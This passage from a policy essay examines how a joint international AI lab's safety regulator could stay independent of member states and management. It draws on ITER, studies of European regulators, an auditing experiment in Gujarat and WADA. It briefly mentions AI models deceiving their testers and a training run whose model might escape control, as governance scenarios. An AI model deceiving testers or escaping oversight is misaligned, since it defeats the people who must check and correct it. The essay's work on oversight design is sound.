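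ASN refused a week before the deadline, and its president listed the problems in *Demande d'engagement de l'assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l'intérieur du cryostat* (2022). ITER expected the machine to produce more neutrons over its lifetime than the design maximum, and it had not shown that it could limit workers' exposure to radiation. It had not finished designing the radiation shields, whose weight would affect the concrete slab under the building. The first two sectors had the wrong dimensions, so the planned welding method might not work. ASN asked ITER not to do anything to those sectors that would be difficult to reverse, and suggested a thorough design review that included outsiders.

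ITER called such requests a normal part of the process, said its schedule had not changed and expected to provide all the answers by the end of April, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator*. In May it lowered the first sector into the assembly pit. Later that year it reported corrosion in the pipes that cool the thermal shields around the vessel. ITER's new director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, concluded that the sector had to come out again, as World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak* reported. ASN criticised ITER for a lack of safety culture in handling some manufacturing faults, including the dimensional errors.

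ASN's refusal had not been about the corrosion, and ITER would not have been ready to weld for several months anyway, so the hold may not have prevented an expensive mistake. It did ensure that ITER could not weld early to meet a tight schedule, and workers could lift the sector out for repair because it was still separate.

The dispute also led ITER to propose a staged safety case, in which the knowledge from each phase supports the request to begin the next. ASN explained that ITER had trouble producing a complete safety case because it needs the results of its first experiments to prepare the later ones.

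At the end of 2025, ITER still needed permission to assemble the vessel and planned to apply in 2026, according to ASNR. It can place sectors in the pit in the meantime, and it lowered the sixth of the nine in July 2026, World Nuclear News' *In pictures* reported. The last sector should follow by mid-2027, according to *Enjeux ITER* (Belpomo, 2026), a presentation by one of ITER's programme managers. Each sector it places makes another refusal more expensive, because ITER might have to lift out more than a thousand tonnes of equipment at a time. The regulator will probably feel more pressure to approve than it did in 2022, even if nobody tries to influence it.

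### Has the regulator become too friendly?

Relations between ITER and the regulator have improved. On 14 April 2026 ASNR exempted the vessel from French and European rules on pressure equipment, an exemption Barabaschi had wanted since shortly after taking office in 2022. ITER's council welcomed the savings in time and money, according to the ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026). Belpomo's presentation lists "important simplifications" and restored trust with ASNR among ITER's achievements.

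The decision had a good technical basis, and an outsider with the same evidence could reasonably have made it, although a sceptic could see in it the first signs of co-optation. The pressure rules came from ordinary nuclear reactors, where cooling-water pressure is the main load. Electromagnetic forces put much more strain on ITER's vessel than pressure does, as the ITER Organization's *Key ruling on ITER vessel strengthens fit-for-purpose fusion regulatory approach* (2026) explained. ASNR's own experts reviewed the claim, and the public had two weeks to comment on the draft, according to ASNR's *Décision 2026-DC-0042* (2026). The vessel is still subject to nuclear safety law.

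ASNR has also kept criticising ITER. In its report on 2025, it said ITER was not paying enough attention to the combined effect of its many technical changes. In July 2026 its inspectors arrived unannounced and found the work they checked broadly satisfactory, but questioned how ITER verified some welds, according to ASNR's *Lettre de suite de l'inspection du 30 juillet 2026* (2026). ASNR publishes these letters on its website, so outsiders can see whether its tone changes.

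### What does the host state want?

ITER is good evidence against the strong sceptical claim that protecting a safety authority from either management or member states gives the other more influence. Neither ITER's management nor its council, on which China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the US and the EU sit, can dismiss the French commissioners who oversee its safety. The new risk is influence from France, which appoints the commissioners and pays for their work.

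France has mixed interests. It hosts ITER but is not formally a member, because ITER Organization lists Euratom, the EU's nuclear energy community, as the party to the treaty. France still contributes both directly and through the EU, and it gains jobs and contracts from the project, but it would also suffer most from an accident. In 2022 its regulator held up the project, even though it was prestigious and Europe was paying almost half the construction costs. This is encouraging, but it is only one case, and a government has little reason to fight over a delay of a few months to a fusion experiment that will not begin its research until the 2030s.

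A country that hosted an AI lab might have less reason to be careful than one that hosts a reactor. Radiation from a reactor would harm the people who live nearby, but a dangerous AI model could cause as much damage on another continent. The jobs, tax revenue and early access to models might go mainly to the host. The host would then get a large share of the benefits of a release but a much smaller share of the risk, so its regulator could be under pressure to approve it.

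The host could also use its regulator against the other members, for example by delaying a licence until they gave the host's companies better terms. In France, the commissioners' protected terms help prevent this, but a joint lab's members could not assume that every host would respect such protections. They could require the regulator to publish its reasons and let an international panel of experts review a long delay.

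Having two host countries, as CERN does, makes it harder for one government to control oversight, but it can also produce conflicting rules. France and Switzerland replaced their separate agreements for this reason. An AI lab with data centres in five countries would have a worse version of this problem, because it could move a training run to the country with the most lenient regulator. Its founders would need one set of rules for all sites, and a regulator in one country would need the right to see what the lab did in the others.

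### Secret work without a settled standard

A regulator needs legal access, and the founders can provide it by copying ITER's rule that immunity does not excuse the lab from safety law. Member states would find that access harder to accept if the lab's work were secret. ITER does peaceful energy research, and its members share all of its intellectual property, according to Belpomo. They lose little when French inspectors read the design documents. If an AI lab also did military work, the other members might fear that the host's inspectors would pass secrets to their own government. They might agree only to inspectors from several member states, which would restore some of the member-state influence that an outside regulator was supposed to remove.

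Expertise would be another obstacle. France had regulated nuclear plants for decades before ITER arrived, and IRSN's specialists could challenge ITER's calculations. Few governments have comparable specialists in frontier models. Without them, the regulator would depend on the lab's engineers to explain the evidence, and management would have the real authority that Aghion and Tirole describe.

Even a well-staffed AI regulator would have less to measure. ASN could compare ITER's expected number of neutrons with the design maximum, and everyone involved could understand the result. There is no agreed unit for a model's tendency to deceive its testers, which makes a refusal easier to attack as arbitrary and an approval harder for outsiders to check.

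The regulator could still set broad objectives and require the lab to show how it meets them. ASNR argues that French nuclear rules can deal with new kinds of facility because they mostly work this way. By contrast, ITER spent years under a detailed pressure-equipment standard that did not suit its machine. But broad objectives leave more to the regulator's judgement, so its independence and competence matter more.

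An AI lab would also want faster answers from its regulator. ASN had a year to review ITER's request, and an AI model could be nearly obsolete after that long. A staged safety case might help, because the regulator could study a model during training instead of waiting until the lab wanted to release it. ITER's first experiments will use ordinary hydrogen and produce no nuclear reactions, so the early stages should be fairly safe even if the project's calculations are wrong. But an AI lab may not know in advance which training run will produce a dangerous ability, so the regulator would have to decide where to put the first hold point without that information.

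## What do measurements and experiments show?

The French regulator at ITER seems fairly free of both ITER's members and its management, but it could be an exception. Political scientists have measured the independence of many national regulators, and a team of economists has run a large experiment with pollution auditors. In this research, elected politicians correspond roughly to a joint lab's member states, and regulated companies to its management. If protection from one side always weakened protection from the other, regulators that were freer of politicians would be less free of companies. Few researchers have measured both kinds of freedom for the same regulators, so there is little direct evidence.

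### Can a regulator serve two masters?

*De facto independence after delegation* (Maggetti, 2007) compares 16 finance, competition and telecoms regulators in ten western European countries. It distinguishes formal independence, which an agency's founding rules give it, from actual independence, which the agency shows in its daily decisions.

Maggetti scored agencies' actual independence from politicians and from companies separately. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) lists the indicators. For both groups, they included how often people moved between the group and the agency, how often the two were in contact, and how much the group influenced regulation. For politicians, Maggetti also considered their influence on the agency's budget and organisation, and how far party politics affected who led it. For companies, he also considered whether the agency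 had enough money and a suitable organisation, and what other professional work its board members did.

Some of these signs are ambiguous. Frequent contact with a company may mean the regulator is too friendly, or that it is investigating thoroughly. An evaluator embedded at an AI company would score badly on this sign from the first day, because the job requires frequent contact.

The analysis used fuzzy sets, a method for samples too small for ordinary statistics. The researcher gives each agency a score from 0 to 1 for how fully it belongs to a group, such as "agencies with high formal independence" or "agencies that are independent of politicians in practice". High formal independence is sufficient for actual independence if every agency scores at least as high on actual as on formal independence, so an agency with 0.8 for formal and 0.3 for actual independence is a counterexample. Formal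 independence is necessary if no agency scores higher on actual than on formal independence, so an agency with 0.4 for formal and 0.7 for actual independence is a counterexample. To test a combination of conditions, researchers give each agency the lowest of its scores on those conditions.

Maggetti found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. According to Gilardi and Maggetti, Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms regulator had strong formal protection but much less independence in practice. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, was more independent than its founding rules suggested. Across the 16 agencies, formal independence accounted for only 5% of the variation in actual independence from politicians.

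The agencies most independent of politicians tended to be older, or to have strong formal protection in a political system with several veto players (parties or institutions that must agree before a government can act). The agencies most independent of companies took an active part in European networks of regulators, which gave them expertise and allies. A joint lab's testers could get similar help from national AI institutes, although most of these belong to governments.

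Maggetti also found that agencies with little independence from politicians had a lot of independence from companies. Gilardi and Maggetti summarise this link as "An agency cannot be a servant of two masters". It supports the strong sceptical claim less than it seems to. The table classes each kind of independence only as high or low, and relies on the assumption that the strong claim holds across agencies as well as within each one.

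| Independence from politicians | Independence from companies | Fits "no two masters"? | Fits the strong sceptical claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Yes | No |
| High | Low | Yes | Yes |
| Low | High | Yes | Yes |
| Low | Low | No | No |

An agency independent of both sides would fit Maggetti's pattern but contradict the strong claim. Thatcher's *Regulation after delegation* found signs that such agencies are possible. European regulators were well insulated from party politics, and their senior staff mostly had careers separate from the companies they regulated. In some countries, regulators and companies also fought each other in court. Overall, Thatcher considered the evidence for independence from companies more mixed than for independence from politicians.

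An agency can also be exposed to both sides at once, as the EU's veterinary committee was during the BSE crisis. *Are regulators the new men in black?*, published in Risk & Regulation, describes a survey which suggests that many regulators run this risk. Of the government-funded regulators, 88% receive their money one year at a time. More than half of all the regulators surveyed don't restrict the jobs their professional staff take before or after working there. A country could tighten the rules on jobs without giving ministers more control over the budget, so a regulator with both weaknesses can fix one without making the other worse.

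Sixteen agencies are too few to establish what makes an agency independent in practice. Maggetti considered at least five possible influences, including an agency's age and how closely companies and government coordinate in its country. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so at least half of the combinations had no agency.

### Do founding rules work?

A larger study is more encouraging about formal independence from politicians. In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) studied the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 regulators in 17 western European countries. They inferred actual independence from how often a new chief executive arrived within six months of a change of government, and from how quickly chief executives turned over in general.

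Formal independence helped modestly. An agency whose formal independence was one standard deviation higher (a typical gap between agencies) scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on actual independence. The rule of law in the agency's country mattered more than any other factor in the analysis. Hanretty and Koop calculated that for Greece's financial regulator to become as independent as Germany's BaFin, Greece would have to match Norway's rule of law and give the regulator some of the strongest formal protection in the sample.

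A joint lab would depend on several countries respecting the law and, as José Bustani's dismissal suggests, on their following a treaty even when it was inconvenient. Founders can do little about this, but they can put the lab's data centres and legal seat in countries whose governments usually obey their own courts.

Hanretty and Koop find an effect of formal independence only after they allow for differences between countries. Without that adjustment, the correlation between formal and actual independence is 0.03, which is practically zero. Part of the reason is probably that strong rules tend to appear where regulators most need protection, which makes the rules look less useful than they are. Gilardi and Maggetti report that governments grant more formal independence where power changes hands often and few political actors can block a change of policy, because investors there have the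 least reason to trust a politician's promise. Something similar could happen with joint labs, because states that distrusted one another would write the strictest rules and might also try hardest to get around them.

Chief executives' careers are a rough guide to independence. A head who stays for 15 years may be well protected or merely obedient. Hanretty and Koop checked the 26 who had served at least 12 years and found little sign of obedience. Short terms are also hard to interpret, since people leave for many reasons. Hanretty and Koop's result weakened slightly when they counted replacements within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six.

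In these examples, governments seldom dismissed a regulator openly. Far more often, they did not reappoint one, as with Abel Mateus, the head of Portugal's competition authority, after he argued with ministers over his tough measures against formerly state-owned utilities. This supports giving a safety head a single, non-renewable term.

The scores are much less informative about money, so a founder cannot assume that an agency with a high score has a secure income. In an earlier article, *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, Hanretty and Koop found that some rules in older indices were unrelated to the rest. In their revised score, fixed and non-renewable terms count for about seven times as much as rules on who controls the budget, because agencies with secure heads did not reliably have secure budgets.

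Independence also does not guarantee good judgement. Gilardi and Maggetti point to the UK's Financial Services Authority, which was independent of ministers both formally and in practice and employed more than 2,500 people. Critics still blamed its "light-touch" approach for failing to prevent the 2008 financial crisis. Politicians at the time were not asking it to be stricter, which weakens the argument a sceptic could make that independence from them made it too gentle with banks.

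### Politicians can switch levers

Politicians who lose one means of influence may make more use of another. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) studied about 700 senior appointments at more than 100 regulators in 16 western European countries between 1996 and 2013. It counted how many appointees had ties to a governing party, for example as a former minister, election candidate or party member.

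In the fifth of the sample with the weakest formal independence, 14% of appointees had ties to a governing party, compared with 35% in the fifth with the strongest. The pattern remained after Ennser-Jedenastik controlled for country and the agency's size and age. Chief executives were also much more likely than other senior appointees to have these ties, which makes sense if the parties wanted influence over decisions.

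Ennser-Jedenastik favours the explanation that ministers who cannot give an agency orders try to put an ally in charge of it. Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a country where parties fill many public posts may need stronger rules to convince investors that its regulators are fair. Ennser-Jedenastik partly deals with this by comparing agencies within the same country. A party member can still be an honest regulator, and the study did not examine the appointees' decisions.

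Both this and Hanretty and Koop's result could be right, though they seem to conflict. A government might appoint an ally, and strong rules might then protect that ally from the next government. Earlier work by Ennser-Jedenastik supports this: heads with ties to the opposition were safer in their posts at agencies with high formal independence. In a joint lab, the coalition of states that chose the first safety head could therefore keep its influence long after losing its council majority. Long terms are still worth having, but they make it more important that a broad majority supports the appointment.

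In these cases, ministers used appointments to regain some of the influence they had given up. The companies did not gain that influence. A rule that protects a regulator from ministers may therefore be less effective than it looks, without leaving the regulator more exposed to companies. To judge a reform, founders would need to watch all the ways a state can exert influence, including those the reform did not change.

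Governments can also change the rules that give a regulator its independence. Thatcher and Rangoni (2023), in *National de-delegation in multi-level settings*, studied attempts by national politicians in Europe to do this. A simple parliamentary majority is often enough to alter a regulator's position, but the EU has limited such attempts by monitoring compliance with its legal requirements, threatening legal action and passing laws that protect regulators. A joint lab set up under EU law could rely on similar enforcement. A lab that included the US or Japan would have no comparable authority above its members, so its founders would need to make the safety provisions in its founding treaty hard to amend.

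### Who influences the Swiss telecoms regulator?

Researchers can also measure independence by asking the people involved. Ingold, Varone and Stokman (2013), in *A social network-based approach to assess de facto independence of regulatory agencies*, surveyed 31 organisations involved in Swiss telecoms regulation, and 25 replied. Each reported who affected its decisions, whose decisions it affected, and which three organisations in the field it considered most important.

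Ingold and colleagues gave more weight to influence from organisations that others considered important. They then subtracted each group's influence on ComCom, the telecoms regulator, from ComCom's influence on the group.

| Group | ComCom's influence on the group | Group's influence on ComCom | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government and parliament | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Telecoms companies | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
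| Other regulators and courts | 0.25 | 0.28 | −0.03 |

Ingold and colleagues conclude that ComCom is most independent of the companies, but the companies score higher only because ComCom influences them more. All three groups had the same influence on ComCom. Regulating the companies is ComCom's job, so it would affect their decisions even if they had captured it. By the same calculation, a safety authority with a veto would seem very independent of the lab's management, because its decisions would matter a great deal to the engineers.

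The middle column is more useful for judging capture, although it also has limits. ComCom's secretary general told the researchers that the companies influenced the regulator through their market behaviour, not their opinions. A regulator that responds to a price rise is doing its job, but the survey could not distinguish this kind of influence from lobbying. Respondents may also have misjudged their own influence.

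Politicians and companies had equal influence on ComCom at the time of the survey, but one survey cannot show whether the influence of one group would grow if the other's shrank. Ingold and colleagues caution against generalising from their case. Using their method before and after a reform would be more informative. The method also identifies outside bodies that other studies tend to miss, such as Switzerland's competition authority, which blocked a telecoms merger that ComCom had supported.

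### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat avoids many of these problems, because the researchers could check the watchdogs' reports against the facts. Since 1996, some of the state's most polluting plants have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor. The plants chose and paid the auditors. An audit cost a plant about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile factory would have cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

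Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned 233 of 473 small and medium-sized plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid each auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated 20% of the measurements on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

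Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant's pollution was within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Under the new system, that share fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits also found that average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator gave its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, to plants far above the limit. More honest reports might have changed little if the regulator had been unable to punish anyone. The World Bank Group's ombudsman had that problem before 2021, because IFC could ignore its findings.

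### Which of the changes worked?

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, so their experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They found some evidence that the accuracy bonus improved reports further in the second year, but they had not randomised the bonus separately.

They argue that each change depended on the others. If a plant could still choose its auditor, rechecks would have little effect, because auditors known for leniency would still get more work. Without rechecks, a better-paid auditor could still take a secret payment from the plant, as economic theory predicts. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to cover the measurements. These arguments are plausible, but only another experiment could confirm them.

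Under the old system, an audit firm could not work for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. Auditors lied anyway while the plants chose and paid them, which suggests that such rules are not enough by themselves. Rotation might still help testers in a joint lab, but relying on it would be risky if management controlled their appointments and pay.

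In the second year of the experiment, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firms reported more truthfully at plants that had not hired them. The improvement therefore did not come only from finding more honest auditors. This is encouraging for a joint lab, which would have few qualified testers to choose from.

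The Gujarat result is weaker evidence about co-optation, because an auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons and had little time to befriend its staff or develop the same habits. Better incentives would also do less to correct testers' honest mistakes, although rechecks by people from outside the lab could catch some of them.

### Did anyone gain the influence the plants lost?

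The plants lost their power over the auditors' appointment and pay, and nobody else gained an equivalent power. A lottery assigned the auditors, so an auditor could not win work by reporting low readings. The researchers set the flat fee in advance, so they could not cut it after an unwelcome report. The colleges that repeated the measurements were licensed to audit only a more polluting class of plants, so they had no prospect of taking over the auditors' clients.

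Duflo and colleagues did not measure political influence on the auditors, so officials could in theory have gained some. But the comparison with the colleges' readings would have revealed distortion by officials as well as by plants. Accuracy improved greatly, so any new distortion must have been much smaller than the old. This is the best experimental evidence against the strong sceptical claim, because the study measured the accuracy of the reports directly, whereas the studies of European regulators infer who influenced whom from reputations, careers and contacts.

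The experiment is weaker evidence about what would happen in a joint lab, because no politician had much to gain from a false reading at one small factory. The new system may have worked partly because the stakes were so low. A state that wanted a model for military use would try much harder to get around a lottery or a fixed budget. Nobody has run a similar experiment in which governments owned the plants and had strong reasons to want favourable reports.

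Rechecking would also be harder for AI than for pollution, where two laboratories can expect similar answers when they measure the same pollutant in the same waste water. Having two teams run the same tests on the same version of a model would expose careless or dishonest reporting, but their agreement would prove little if neither had thought to test for a particular danger. Choosing the team by lottery would be difficult too. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, while a joint lab might have only three or four qualified teams, and its management could get to know all of them.

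## Do mixed designs escape the trade-off?

The changes in Gujarat probably worked best together, and the founders of a joint lab could combine protections too. In a mixed design, several parties share the powers over the safety authority and none holds them all. Founders can divide a power, for example by letting one party nominate the authority's head and another make the appointment. They can remove a power, for example by limiting the head to a single term so that nobody can promise reappointment. They can allow overrides but publish every one. They can also require two separate bodies to approve a training run.

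### Divided appointments

When one party nominates candidates and another appoints from that list, neither can fill the post alone. Under Petropoulos and colleagues' proposal, sitting members of the Mission Alignment Board would nominate their successors and politicians would approve them. This protects a board while the two parties want different things. But if the lab's management drew up the list, the largest state chose from it, and both wanted fast releases, they could settle on a lenient head without discussing it.

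Nominators also have more influence than the formal rule suggests. Suppose ten people are qualified to lead the authority and three of them usually agree with management. Nominators who favour management can shortlist just those three, so whoever the states choose will usually agree with management. Anyone who cannot control the appointment therefore has a reason to capture the nominators, who may be part-time, unpaid and little known.

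The states could insist on a right to reject the whole list, but using it would leave the post empty. Two nominating bodies with different funders, each supplying half the names, would be harder to capture than one.

### Fixed terms and prepaid budgets

Removing a means of control protects the authority even when every party wants the same thing. Suppose the authority has seven members who each serve a single seven-year term, with one seat opening every year. A government that controlled every new appointment would still need four years to choose a majority, and the lab would have built several generations of models by then. To start the rotation, the founders would have to give the first members staggered terms of one to seven years. They could assign these by lot so that no state could bargain for the longest.

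The same rule would make a bad first board hard to replace. Ennser-Jedenastik found that governing parties place more allies at well-protected regulators, which suggests that states would compete fiercely for the first seats.

A protected budget is harder to achieve than a protected term, because states can break a promise to pay. Stricker (2026), in *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*, described this problem at two international nonproliferation agencies, both of which the State Department credits with advancing American national security. A funding formula in a treaty would do little for a safety authority if its largest contributor stopped paying.

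A reserve would help if a member stopped paying. A reserve equal to one year of the authority's budget would cover the gap for five years if that member had paid a fifth of the costs, but for less than two years if it had paid 52%. The founders would have to put the money in before the lab started work.

### Published overrides

Publication leaves the council's power intact but makes ministers answer for each override. It also gives the authority's head less reason to soften a finding, because the public will know that the council made the final decision. Publication works best on governments whose voters or parliaments care about safety. A government that had promised to win an AI race might want to advertise that it had overruled the testers.

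Secrecy is a more basic obstacle, because a finding might explain how a model helps someone build a weapon, or show rivals which training methods work. The council could still report publicly that the authority objected, that the council overruled the objection, and how each state voted, while cleared representatives of every member read the full finding.

Neither management nor the state that wanted the release should decide what to keep secret. A judge or a small panel could decide instead, and each redaction could expire after a year or two unless the judge or panel renewed it. Even then, the public would know that a dispute had occurred but could not tell who was right.

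### Why split the evidence?

A joint lab could also give different evidence to different bodies. For example, one could test the finished model while another examined the training records. *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) showed that dividing the work like this can protect against capture even if every regulator is self-interested.

A regulator that sees only part of the evidence cannot tell how much management would gain from its silence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the testers find a problem. Management would gain 100 if they hid it, but only 40 if the other body had also found a problem, because the release would then be late anyway. A single authority with all the evidence would know when the gain was 100 and could bargain over all of it. To be sure management would agree, testers who knew nothing about the other body's work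 would have to bargain as if the gain were only 40. If a tenth of management's gain can reach the regulator as favours, the most the testers can count on is 4, compared with 10 for the single authority, so the council can make honesty worthwhile with a smaller reward.

The result assumes cautious regulators, because Laffont and Martimort considered only "safe" offers, which the firm would accept whatever its circumstances. If the other body finds nothing four times out of five, testers who always demanded 100 would average 80, twice as much as testers who asked for 40. But if management refused, it would have proof that the testers had tried to sell their silence, so most people would probably not risk demanding 100.

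A year later, in *Multiregulation and Development*, Laffont (2000) conceded a bigger weakness in the argument, which assumes that the separate regulators will not collude. If they colluded perfectly, they would behave like a single regulator. He also warned that bodies that supervise each other can easily trade favours. The national supervisors at the European Banking Authority were in that position, since each might one day need the others' votes. In a joint lab, the two bodies would recruit from the same small field, and their staff would probably be friends.

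Separating the two bodies also makes it easier to miss a danger that is hard to recognise. A gap in the training records and an odd answer in a test may each look harmless, and only someone who sees both will worry. The two bodies could therefore write and sign their findings separately, then exchange all their evidence before the final decision. Neither would know the other's findings while management could still bargain over the reports.

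Work can also be divided by time. *The Public Management of Risk* (Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet, 2010) compares one body that inspects a firm before an accident and investigates afterwards with two bodies that each do one job. In the model, large favours are disproportionately hard to hide. A single body can take its reward in small amounts on many occasions, but an inspector who expects a separate investigation has fewer occasions to take one safely. Separation therefore makes capture harder, and investigations after accidents become more frequent.

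Canada made this change in aviation, where its Department of Transport used to set safety standards, run airports and air traffic control, enforce the rules and investigate accidents. Concern about the department's independence led the government to create a separate accident investigation board. A joint lab could do the same without delaying any release, because the investigators would start work only after something had gone wrong. But investigators prevent accidents mainly by making people afraid of being found out later, which helps little if the first serious accident is a catastrophe.

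### Two bodies and one disputed run

Suppose a joint lab wants to start a large training run, and its engineers disagree about whether the resulting model could escape their control. Two bodies examine the plan. Each has a 30% chance of approving the run if it is dangerous and a 10% chance of blocking it if it is safe.

If both must approve and their mistakes are independent, a dangerous run goes ahead with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If either can approve alone, the probability is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, so adding a second body makes the lab less safe. Such a rule could arise by accident if management could choose which body to ask, perhaps by describing the run as research instead of product development.

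The two bodies may not err independently. Suppose pressure to keep up with a rival makes both approve 20% of dangerous runs, whatever the evidence. The rest of the time, each errs independently with probability 0.125. Each body is still wrong 30% of the time overall, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But the probability that both approve is now

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125² ≈ 0.21.

| Rule | Dangerous run approved, independent errors | Dangerous run approved, shared pressure | Safe run blocked, independent errors |
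|---|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Both must approve | 9% | 21% | 19% |
| Either may approve | 51% | 39% | 1% |

The second approval cuts the risk by 70% if the two bodies' errors are independent, but by less than 30% if both bodies face the same pressure. Under shared pressure, a third body would barely help, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the 20% of cases in which everyone gives way. Founders would gain more from a second body unaffected by the race than from several more bodies like the first. The second body should use its own tests, and preferably have a different funder and recruit people from outside the lab's usual circle. If both bodies rely on the same engineer to explain a strange result, they may make the same mistake even without pressure.

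Requiring both approvals also nearly doubles the share of safe runs that the lab loses, from 10% to 19%. Laffont gives a formula for when this is worthwhile, building on work by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz. Let ν be the share of runs that are safe, *W* the value of a safe run and *V* the loss from a dangerous one. Let *p*₁ be a body's chance of approving a dangerous run and *p*₂ its chance of blocking a safe one. With independent errors, requiring both approvals is better than letting either body approve alone if

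(1 − ν) × *p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁) × *V* > ν × *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₂) × *W*.

The same condition determines whether requiring two approvals is better than relying on a single body. If one run in 100 is dangerous, the loss from a dangerous run must exceed about 42 times the value of a safe one for the second approval to be worthwhile. If both bodies face the same pressure, the second catches fewer dangerous runs, and the threshold rises to about 100. A run that risks mass casualties would easily meet either threshold, but one whose worst result is an embarrassing product would meet neither, so a lab might require the second approval only for its largest runs.

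Management could also keep resubmitting a run until it was approved. If both bodies judged a dangerous run from scratch each time, with independent errors, its chance of approval would be 9% on the first attempt but 38% over five. The lab's rules should therefore require new evidence or a changed plan before a second application.

### The World Anti-Doping Agency

Governments and the Olympic movement have shared control of the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) since its foundation in 1999. Each side fills half of WADA's board and is supposed to provide half of its core funding. WADA sets the worldwide anti-doping rules and can appeal against the decisions of national agencies and sports federations. The governments correspond to a joint lab's member states, and the sports bodies roughly correspond to its management, since they run the events and suffer when a star is banned. But both sides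 may want the same athlete cleared, because a medal pleases them both.

For two decades WADA's presidency alternated between the sports movement and governments. Craig Reedie, who became president in 2014, was also a vice-president of the International Olympic Committee (IOC) until 2016. In the year he left that post, WADA urged the IOC to exclude Russia from the Rio Olympics over its state-run doping programme, but the IOC declined to impose a complete ban. Reforms that began in 2018 required the president and vice-president to be independent of both sides, added independent members to the executive committee and created a committee to vet candidates. The current president, Witold Bańka, was Poland's sports minister until shortly before he took office in 2020. An independence rule that covers only current posts can still admit presidents who remain loyal to a side they recently served.

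### The Chinese swimmers

In early 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for a banned heart drug. Chinese authorities concluded that the swimmers had eaten contaminated food, and WADA accepted this and did not appeal. Eleven of the swimmers competed at the Tokyo Olympics that summer. Journalists revealed the case in 2024. According to the law firm Steptoe's *US Tensions with WADA Continue Against an Olympic Backdrop* (2026), WADA had kept the case even from its own executive board.

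An investigator chosen by WADA found that it had not mishandled the case. Travis Tygart, who heads the US Anti-Doping Agency, disagreed. In a statement the agency published, he argued that WADA's leaders broke their own rules by failing to find any violations or make the cases public.

The food explanation may be correct, and nothing in these accounts proves that China or the sports bodies influenced WADA's decision. Still, the case shows a limit of divided appointments. Governments and sports bodies had equal power over the board, but that could not protect the decision if the board did not know about it. A decision to take no action is especially easy to overlook. A joint lab's safety authority could be required to log every warning it decides not to pursue, with its reasons, and show the log to every member state.

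### The missing American money

The US government withheld its WADA dues for 2024 under President Biden and for 2025 and 2026 under President Trump. By November 2026 it owed $11.4 million, according to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026). A law that Trump signed in February 2026 made payment conditional on an outside audit showing that WADA's leadership is doing its duty (Fox Mandal, *US Law Makes WADA Funding Contingent on Independent Audit*, 2026). Bańka replied that the contribution was not conditional. Sara Carter, the director of US drug control policy, said the US would not be "bullied or manipulated" into paying without an audit (Washington Examiner, *New appropriations legislation halts US dues payment to World Anti-Doping Agency*).

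Asking for an audit is a reasonable way to hold WADA accountable, and the condition does not require a particular verdict on the swimmers. But one government set the condition by itself, after a decision it disliked, and will judge whether WADA has met it. If every member did the same, WADA would have to satisfy dozens of different tests to receive its budget.

WADA's funding rule makes the problem worse. The Olympic movement matches what governments contribute, so when a government does not pay, WADA may lose the matching money as well. The American dues for 2026 were just under $4 million, about 8% of that year's budget, and the total loss could be twice that. The rule is meant to keep the two sides equal, but it can double a single government's influence. A joint lab with two groups of funders should let one group's payments continue, or even rise, when a member of the other group defaults.

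WADA had a deficit of $3.1 million in 2024. It has since cut research funding, limited travel and left some posts vacant. Carveth (2026) reported in *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* that a WADA committee now considers finances the agency's biggest risk. Russia has not paid either. It blames sanctions and says a bank may have frozen one of its payments. Even so, WADA had received 88% of governments' 2026 dues by September, and in November its board approved an 8.5% budget increase for 2027.

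The IOC has sided with WADA. According to Steptoe, Utah could host the 2034 Winter Olympics only by accepting a clause that lets the IOC move the Games if the US undermines WADA's authority. A mixed design is supposed to work this way, with one side using its leverage to protect the watchdog from the other. The IOC's support may be less reliable in a case that threatens the Games.

WADA also considered its own penalty for governments that withhold their dues. Its executive committee discussed rules on the matter after reports of a proposal to bar those governments' officials from sporting events. The committee put off a decision, according to *World Anti-Doping Agency Tables Funds Withholding Discussion, Area of Conflict with U.S* (2026). A joint lab could impose a stronger penalty by suspending a defaulting state's access to new models, but that might drive out a member the lab needed.

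### Who tests the host's athletes?

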